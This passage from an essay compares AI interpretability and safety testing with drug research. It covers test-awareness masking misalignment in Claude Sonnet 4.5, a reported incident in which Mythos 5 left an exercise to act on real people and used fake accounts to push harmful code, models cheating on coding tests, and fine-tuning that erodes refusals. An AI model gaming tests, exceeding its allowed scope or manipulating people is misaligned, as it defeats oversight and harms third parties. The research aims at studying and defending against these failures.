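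Zittrain proposes a public record of where society relies on unexplained answers, with copies of important models and data held where academics can study them. London could accept most of that, but his examples suggest that such a record would include only the gaps in understanding that people know about. The developers of rofecoxib thought they understood COX-2, so they wouldn't have listed the drug.

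### How much should researchers try to explain?

Researchers who study the inside of models disagree about how complete an explanation to aim for. The most ambitious work, called mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations in detail. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that his team at Google DeepMind had moved away from that goal. The team would work on problems that matter for the safety of future AI and judge progress by results on concrete tasks, such as discovering a goal that other researchers had secretly trained into a model.

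The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns that people can often name. It measured success by how accurately the patterns reproduced the original activity. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, improving that score taught the team little about whether the tools were useful, and it learned more by trying to use them. For instance, the researchers had predicted that detectors built from these patterns would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Belmaker made a similar complaint about lithium research.

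The team's main example of the better approach comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In Anthropic's usual tests for misalignment, meaning behavior that conflicts with the developers' intentions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate had dropped to 0 percent, but the model had also become much better at recognizing tests. A group led by Jack Lindsey used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the model showed misaligned behavior in about 8 percent of cases.

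Lindsey's group did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model. The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of the test and may have had side effects, so the 8 percent does not reliably estimate its behavior in ordinary use, but it did show that the 0 percent was wrong.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argues that the better researchers understand why an alignment method works, the more likely it is to keep working on future models, or at least the more likely they are to get some warning before it fails. Using a method without that understanding is like fixing broken software by changing settings until it runs.

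Gao also thinks the field is progressing faster than its critics acknowledge. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words, to explain one simple behavior, and each head had 64 channels. Gao's team now explains behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team does this in small models trained to be easy to understand, and every existing method still scores zero on the strictest measures researchers have devised.

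The drugs offer evidence for and against Gao's claim. Knowing how aspirin works let doctors tell patients how to keep ibuprofen from interfering with it. But the explanation of how the paracetamol antidote works wrongly implied that it would not help patients who arrived late. Doctors can use an explanation to predict when a treatment will fail only if the explanation covers everything the treatment does.

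One critic replying to Gao doubts that anyone could achieve that for a large model, because there is too much detail for a person to hold in mind. Also, when researchers disable one component of a model, others partly compensate (an effect called self-repair), so the experiment understates what the component normally does. Geneticists have the same problem when they study mice that lack a gene.

A supporter of Gao's position answers that the practical methods also have a limit. Many of them detect a signal of bad behavior and train the model to reduce that signal, which may teach the model to hide the behavior instead of stopping it. Few drugs have a similar problem. The closest case is antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply.

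Nanda's critics object that the most important discoveries rarely start with a plan for using them. One writes that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would change. Some of the drug histories fit this view well. The researchers who isolated prostaglandins in 1935 weren't trying to explain aspirin, and identifying thalidomide's target led to a new way of designing drugs that hardly anyone had expected. Others reply that most progress comes from small improvements, and some of the drug histories support this too, since low-dose aspirin, the paracetamol antidote and amiloride all relied on partial explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* allows for research driven by curiosity, but recommends exploring for about two weeks and then finding a task that can test the result, a deadline that few of the discoveries about these drugs would have met.

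### When a model is safe because it is weak

Gao's question about when a method will stop working matters in practice for the safety of current models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic argues that the models are probably not concealing any strong abilities and that the faults it knows about should do little harm. It considers a severe hidden fault very unlikely, based on experience with earlier models and the results of alignment tests. If there is one anyway, safeguards might still limit the damage.

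Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

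This is like calling a drug safe because the dose is too small to hurt anyone. It may well be true, but it gives no assurance about a larger dose, and AI models keep getting more capable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Doctors can calculate how far metformin will build up in the blood as the kidneys fail, and stop the drug in time. Nobody has a comparable formula for AI models, and Anthropic notes among its report's limitations that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

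An earlier review, METR (2026), considered a similar report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 in March. METR was more confident in the report's conclusion because the public had already used the model for some weeks without a major incident. This evidence resembles the monitoring that follows a drug's approval. Such monitoring quickly reveals a product that harms many users in an obvious way. It did poorly with rofecoxib, whose harm looked like ordinary heart disease, and it can't reveal what a model would do in a situation that has not yet come up.

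### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Human biology changes very slowly, so evidence about a drug lasts. Doctors can still rely on ISIS-2, the aspirin trial from 1988. Evidence about an AI model goes out of date much sooner. METR's March review covered Claude Opus 4.6, but by August Anthropic was mainly assessing Mythos 5 and an unreleased model it called Model 2.

An explanation that applied to only one AI model would be of little use if it took even a year to find, and aspirin's took seventy. One that held from one model to the next could be more useful than most explanations of drugs, because without it developers have to repeat their tests every few months. Researchers would still have to check that the explanation held for each new model.

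Models are also far easier to study than patients. Researchers with access to a model can read every number in it, change any of them, and rerun the model from the same starting point. To test the role of one amino acid in anesthesia, scientists had to breed a special mouse, which turned out to have memory problems of its own. Explanations of models should therefore be easier to find than explanations of drugs, but models are also easier to test. ISIS-2 needed hundreds of hospitals, while a developer can compare thousands of runs of a model in a day. Easy access alone doesn't make explaining models a better use of effort than testing them.

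The most serious difference from drugs is that an AI model may act differently when it is being tested. Patients can also respond to being in a trial, and a placebo doesn't fully correct for this when they can tell what they are getting, as with ketamine. But when a safety committee counted heart attacks among patients taking rofecoxib, the counting didn't prevent any of them.

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 an exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The testers had left the model connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case it used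 fake accounts to press a real developer to approve harmful code.

Newer models behaved better in such tests, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the reason. Training may have improved the models, or the models may have recognized that they were being tested. Either explanation fits the test results, but only the first gives reason to expect better behavior in real use.

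More testing of the same kind would not settle this. By the rule used earlier for metformin and lactic acidosis, a model that misbehaved in none of 43 runs could still misbehave about 7 percent of the time. If it misbehaved in none of 4,300, that limit would fall to 0.07 percent, but it would apply only to behavior in tests. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic in March was over this point, since a model's awareness of being tested could make the alignment test results weaker evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has just taught its models to do well on the tests.

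London's argument depends on tests measuring what they are supposed to measure. This is a reasonable assumption for a model that only reads photographs of the retina, because the photographs look much the same in a trial as in a clinic. London would also limit a model to the tasks it has been tested on, which is hardly possible with a general-purpose model that people use for almost anything. For such models, researchers need evidence besides behavior, and the obvious place to look is inside the model. Lindsey's group found useful evidence there without anything close to a full explanation. But their method needs checking on each new model, because a failed attempt to suppress a model's awareness of the test could look just like good behavior.

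## What has explanation added to AI training methods that already worked?

Researchers have studied three AI training methods closely enough for us to ask what explaining them added. Batch normalization speeds up training, safety fine-tuning trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, and inoculation prompting keeps a model from learning unwanted behavior from its training examples.

### Batch normalization

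A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, two researchers at Google, proposed rescaling those numbers during training, when a computer shows the network a small batch of examples at a time. For each number *x* in a layer, batch normalization finds the mean *μ* and variance *σ*² across the batch and replaces *x* with

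*y* = *γ*(*x* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + *ε*) + *β*.

The network learns *γ* and *β* during training, and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With this change, an image classifier reached its old accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps, and within a few years most image networks used it.

Ioffe and Szegedy thought training was slow because each layer had to keep adapting as earlier layers changed the range of numbers they passed on. They called this internal covariate shift and believed that their method, batch normalization, reduced it. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT tested the idea by adding random noise after the normalization, so that the layers' inputs shifted more than in a network without normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization. Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation was therefore mostly wrong,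 but it had led them to a useful method, as Cade's theory about uric acid had led him to lithium.

Santurkar's group argued instead that batch normalization makes the training error change more smoothly as the network's settings change, so each training step can adjust the settings more without overshooting. This explanation fits the experiments better. But some other ways of rescaling the values inside the network worked about as well, so engineers had little reason to change their methods.

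A narrower finding, about why batch normalization helps very deep networks train, had more practical value. Many deep networks consist of blocks that each add their output to their input. If a block's output varies as much as its input, the variance doubles at every block and grows by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion, after 50 blocks. With batch normalization inside each block, the block's output starts with a variance of about 1, so the total after 50 blocks is only about 51. Soham De and Samuel Smith at DeepMind pointed this out in 2020. They showed that multiplying each block's output by a learned number that starts at zero has much the same effect and lets very deep networks train without batch normalization.

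The next year, De, Smith and two colleagues listed four useful effects of batch normalization and found a substitute for each. One of the resulting networks matched the accuracy of a leading image classifier and trained up to 8.7 times as fast. Batch normalization was worth replacing because it lets the examples in a batch affect each other's results and works badly when batches are small. Engineers had discovered both problems in practice, but removing the method without losing its benefits depended on the explanation, which came from measuring signals inside networks. The gain was limited, because the new networks never replaced batch normalization in everyday use, and language models mostly use another kind of normalization that doesn't depend on the batch.

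### How deep does safety fine-tuning go?

Chatbots write their replies one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers knew from testing that safety fine-tuning works on most plainly harmful requests. They also knew that further fine-tuning can weaken it, even when the new examples are harmless.

In 2024 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues offered a reason in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared models' next-token predictions before and after safety training. On harmful replies, the predictions differed a lot over the first few tokens and much less after that. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. They studied a Llama model, where the KL divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, fell from about 1.8 at the start of a reply to about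 0.5 later. Such shallow training can succeed because a reply that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal, even in a model with no safety training. But if something gets the model past the opening, little stops it from continuing with the harmful reply.

Qi's group proposed two changes. One adds training examples in which a reply starts badly and then turns into a refusal, so the model learns to recover. The other limits how much later fine-tuning can alter the first few tokens. Both made models more robust in the group's tests. Outside testing had revealed the weakness, and comparing the predictions showed where in the reply to fix it. The comparison used only the probabilities a model assigns to words, so nobody had to work out what was happening inside the network.

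Bach and colleagues argue that training stops at the opening because the training signal is weaker for later tokens. This is partly because an early token influences everything after it. To find where training was incomplete, they looked for tokens that the original model rates as more likely than the safety-trained model does. Lowering the scores of these tokens as the model wrote reduced the success rate of one kind of manipulation from 47.5 to 0.2 percent. A training method based on the same idea cut success rates by 48 to 98 percent in Llama and Qwen models.

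Those gains are large, but they don't establish the explanation. Each model's probabilities add up to 1, so any training that changes them must make some tokens less likely, and finding such tokens doesn't show that the training is unfinished. Most of the tokens Bach and colleagues found were punctuation, formatting and common words. A simpler explanation for shallow training is also available, which is that ordinary safety examples rarely include a reply that has already gone wrong, so the model gets little practice at stopping partway.

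Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, put more of the blame on the wording of refusals. Half of one Llama model's replies to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening for replies to ordinary requests appeared in about 1 percent of them. A model trained to give a fixed refusal learned it within about 100 training steps, as quickly as it learned an unrelated fixed sentence. The researchers suggest that a model learns a stock refusal with little connection to the meaning of the request, so later training easily overwrites it.

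They propose training on replies that explain why the particular request is harmful. They compared these replies with stock refusals on three models with no prior safety training, both with and without a version of Qi's recovery examples. They then fine-tuned every model on 10,000 harmless examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful reply before and after this fine-tuning.

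| Safety training | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusals | 49.3 → 74.8 | 23.9 → 86.5 | 41.9 → 79.8 |
| Stock refusals with recovery | 64.8 → 76.4 | 15.7 → 85.2 | 77.4 → 82.0 |
| Explained refusals | 28.8 → 58.7 | 10.5 → 70.1 | 35.1 → 60.6 |
| Explained refusals with recovery | 36.8 → 68.8 | 15.4 → 74.2 | 63.8 → 79.5 |

Explained refusals did best at both stages in every model. Zhang and colleagues say the recovery examples slowed the loss of safety but made the models somewhat less safe to begin with. But the loss was smaller only where the model had started out less safe, and so had less safety to lose. Adding recovery examples to explained refusals left all three models less safe at the end than explained refusals alone.

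This isn't a fair test of Qi's method, which Qi's group designed for models that already refuse and for attempts to get past the refusal, whereas Zhang's group asked for harmful things directly. The result still suggests that depth isn't the whole problem. The wording of refusals isn't either, since even the models trained on explained refusals gave harmful replies to 59 to 70 percent of the requests after the harmless fine-tuning. Zhang's group found its remedy mostly by studying what models write, and used measurements of the training signal as supporting evidence.

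### Inoculation prompting

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The effect didn't show up in the usual tests when the training prompts asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class.

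Inoculation prompting works in a similar way. When training examples teach something unwanted along with something useful, and rewriting them is impractical, a developer can add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior, then remove the instruction after training. Two groups described the method in October 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model answered later questions in English, often in capitals.

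Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on coding solutions that passed the one visible test but failed on other inputs. Models that were told to cheat in this way during training cheated less afterwards. With two of the four instructions, a small Qwen model wrote more correct solutions than before training, although every example it had trained on was a cheat. It had presumably still learned to write proper code and follow instructions.

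Tan's group suggests that the instruction works by making the bad behavior less surprising. In ordinary training, if the model gives the next token in an example a probability *p*, the error is −log *p*, and the push to raise that token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*. If a model gives the first Spanish word a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 0.9, the push drops to 0.1, so training pushes the model much less toward speaking Spanish in general.

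Tests of different prompts mostly fit this account. For insecure code, Tan and colleagues found that two prompts worked, one calling the model malicious and the other describing subtle errors in its code. A prompt worded almost the same as the second, but without the errors, did nothing. They also taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then inoculated against Spanish about as well as a direct instruction, though "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals.

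Wichers's group used the idea to choose prompts. They measured how strongly each candidate prompt brought out the bad behavior before training, then how well it inoculated the model. The two measures correlated at 0.57 for cheating on code, 0.57 for agreeing with a user's wrong answers, 0.69 for abusive replies and 0.90 for a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. A developer can run this test without looking inside the model or knowing why it works.

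Some results don't fit the test. None of the instructions made the small Qwen model cheat before training, so by the test none should have worked, but they did. Perhaps the model learned to follow the instruction during training. Three other prompts made another model agree with wrong answers but were poor inoculations. Neither group can explain why "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

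According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks, and that the company had begun using it to train Claude.

### Prompts that bring the behavior back

Tan's group had already noticed that an inoculated model could still misbehave under some prompts. After inoculation against insecure code, even the prompt "You write secure code" could trigger the misbehavior. They suggested that the model may learn to show the behavior only when something in the prompt triggers it. That follows fairly naturally from their account, but they found the problem by trying different prompts.

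In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 in an unusual format, whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. They trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and then asked them questions in the same unusual format. The inoculation failed in one of the ten models, which they left out of the results.

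| | Not inoculated | Inoculated, no added prompt | Inoculated, with the training instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says its name is Hitler | 31% | Near 0% in most models | Nearly 100% |
| Misaligned answers to general questions | 11% | 6% | 13% |

With the training instruction restored, the inoculated models did worse than models that had never been inoculated. Prompts that merely resembled the instruction also brought the persona back, as did some that said the opposite, such as "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The results varied a lot between models, and "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some but produced the persona in up to 90 percent of another's replies. A differently worded inoculation suppressed the persona in every model, and only prompts very close to it brought the persona back.

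This happens with other methods too. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary conversations, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time in standard tests, even if 90 percent of the examples were insecure code. The rate was about 25 percent when the prompt asked for answers formatted like code, so a developer who ran only the standard tests would have missed the problem.

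The problem may be smaller in Claude, since Anthropic trains its models on replies they write themselves, with their reasoning included. Dubiński and colleagues tested the effect of both conditions by fine-tuning models to give false answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers, the original instruction brought out misalignment 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.6 percent when it was trained on another model's. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1 percent with reasoning in the examples and 6.3 percent when it was removed. But they didn't test reinforcement learning, which Anthropic uses, so these results can't be used to estimate a rate for Claude.

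### Predicting those prompts from inside the model

If a prompt with the opposite meaning can bring the behavior back, a developer can't find the dangerous prompts by reading them. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict these prompts from the model's internal activity. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on five sets of bad advice, with an instruction to be malicious and evil. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2 percent of the time with no added prompt and 48.1 percent of the time with the training instruction.

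For each of 18 prompts, the researchers recorded the numbers in one layer of the network just before the model began its reply. They compared these with the average for the inoculated training examples, using the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, which is 1 when they point the same way. They then checked whether the prompts with the highest similarity also produced the most misbehavior, and repeated the check using a standard measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. In a second experiment, they inoculated models against writing in capitals. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 means that the measure puts the prompts in exactly the order of how much of the behavior they produced.

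| Behavior and model | Internal similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The text measure probably failed on capitals because "Do not write in uppercase" reads a lot like the training instruction, while "Write like a royal herald" doesn't. The internal measure showed which of the two put the model in a state similar to its state during training.

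This is good evidence that looking inside a model can identify dangerous prompts better than reading them, but it doesn't show that looking inside beats testing. Anyone with a prompt can run it a few dozen times and count the bad answers, which is how Kwon and colleagues found out which prompts were dangerous. The internal measure should take less work, since the model doesn't have to write replies and nobody has to grade them, so it might help a developer search through millions of prompts. Nobody has yet shown that it finds dangerous prompts that testers had missed.

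The study is also limited to one family of models and a few dozen prompts that the researchers picked by hand. They used the layer where the correlation was highest, which may make the internal measure look better than it is, and they didn't change the internal state to see whether the behavior changed with it.

### Methods built on the explanation

If inoculation works by reducing the pressure to learn a behavior, then anything that makes the model show the behavior during training should work as well as an instruction. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inoculation Adapters*, using adapters, which are small sets of extra numbers that a developer can train separately, attach to a model and remove. They trained one adapter to produce only the bad behavior. With that adapter attached and frozen, they trained a second one on the mixed examples, then discarded the first.

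This helps where no prompt can bring out the behavior beforehand, for instance because the model refuses or doesn't yet have the skill. In three such cases, inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods at keeping the behavior out, and the adapters were among the best. With the basic adapter, far fewer prompts brought the behavior back. On average over nine experiments, the adapters had the best trade-offs between keeping the useful behavior and losing the bad one, but the confidence intervals were too wide to say by how much.

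The same comparison included two methods that act directly on a model's internal activity. One pushes the activity toward the bad behavior during training, and it did about as well as inoculation prompting overall and better in two of the three hard cases. The other removes the part of the activity that represents the unwanted concept, and it did worse on average. The adapters did best, and they didn't require anyone to locate the behavior inside the network. They were based on an explanation of how training works, which researchers had tested by comparing prompts.

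Another attempt to build on the explanation was less successful. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) reasoned that everyday prompts can set off a trigger made of ordinary words because they contain similar words. They invented a new token and trained a large model on documents describing it as marking a special setting where AIs are allowed to misbehave. They then used the token as the inoculation. Risky advice fell from 49 to 21 percent of answers, and broader misalignment from 41 to 17 percent. An ordinary inoculation prompt reduced risky advice more and broader misalignment about equally. The results didn't carry over reliably to a smaller and a larger model, and prompts similar to the training ones still brought out misbehavior without the token.

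### Has interpretability improved practice more widely?

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) argues that explaining how models work has helped improve AI. Potts's examples include a 2013 analysis of an image classifier that led to a better one, and the discovery of components in language models that continue repeated patterns, which helped researchers design other kinds of network. He also counts informal analysis of how models learn and behave as interpretability. By that definition, nearly every improvement in AI would count as a result of interpretability, including the way Wichers's group chose its prompts. His broader claim is therefore hard to disagree with, but we learn little from it about the value of studying a model's internal workings.

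Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, are more critical of their own field. They cite a comparison in which prompting and fine-tuning often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. Other researchers cite interpretability papers, but seldom as the reason for changing how they train or test a model. Even at a 2025 workshop on making the research useful, about a fifth of the submissions were marked as not useful enough by at least one reviewer. One method traces a robot's performance back to individual training examples, and achieved the best results to date with a third of the original data. But Orgad and colleagues say such successes are a small part of the literature.

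Potts concedes the most on safety, where he thinks the gains have come mainly from testing behavior, adjusting training and designing software well. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users excessively. People noticed this from its replies, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to look inside the network. Potts wrote that he still lacked a success story for interpretability in safety. A few months later he could have cited work by Lindsey's group on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed that a perfect test score was misleading, although it didn't make the model safer.
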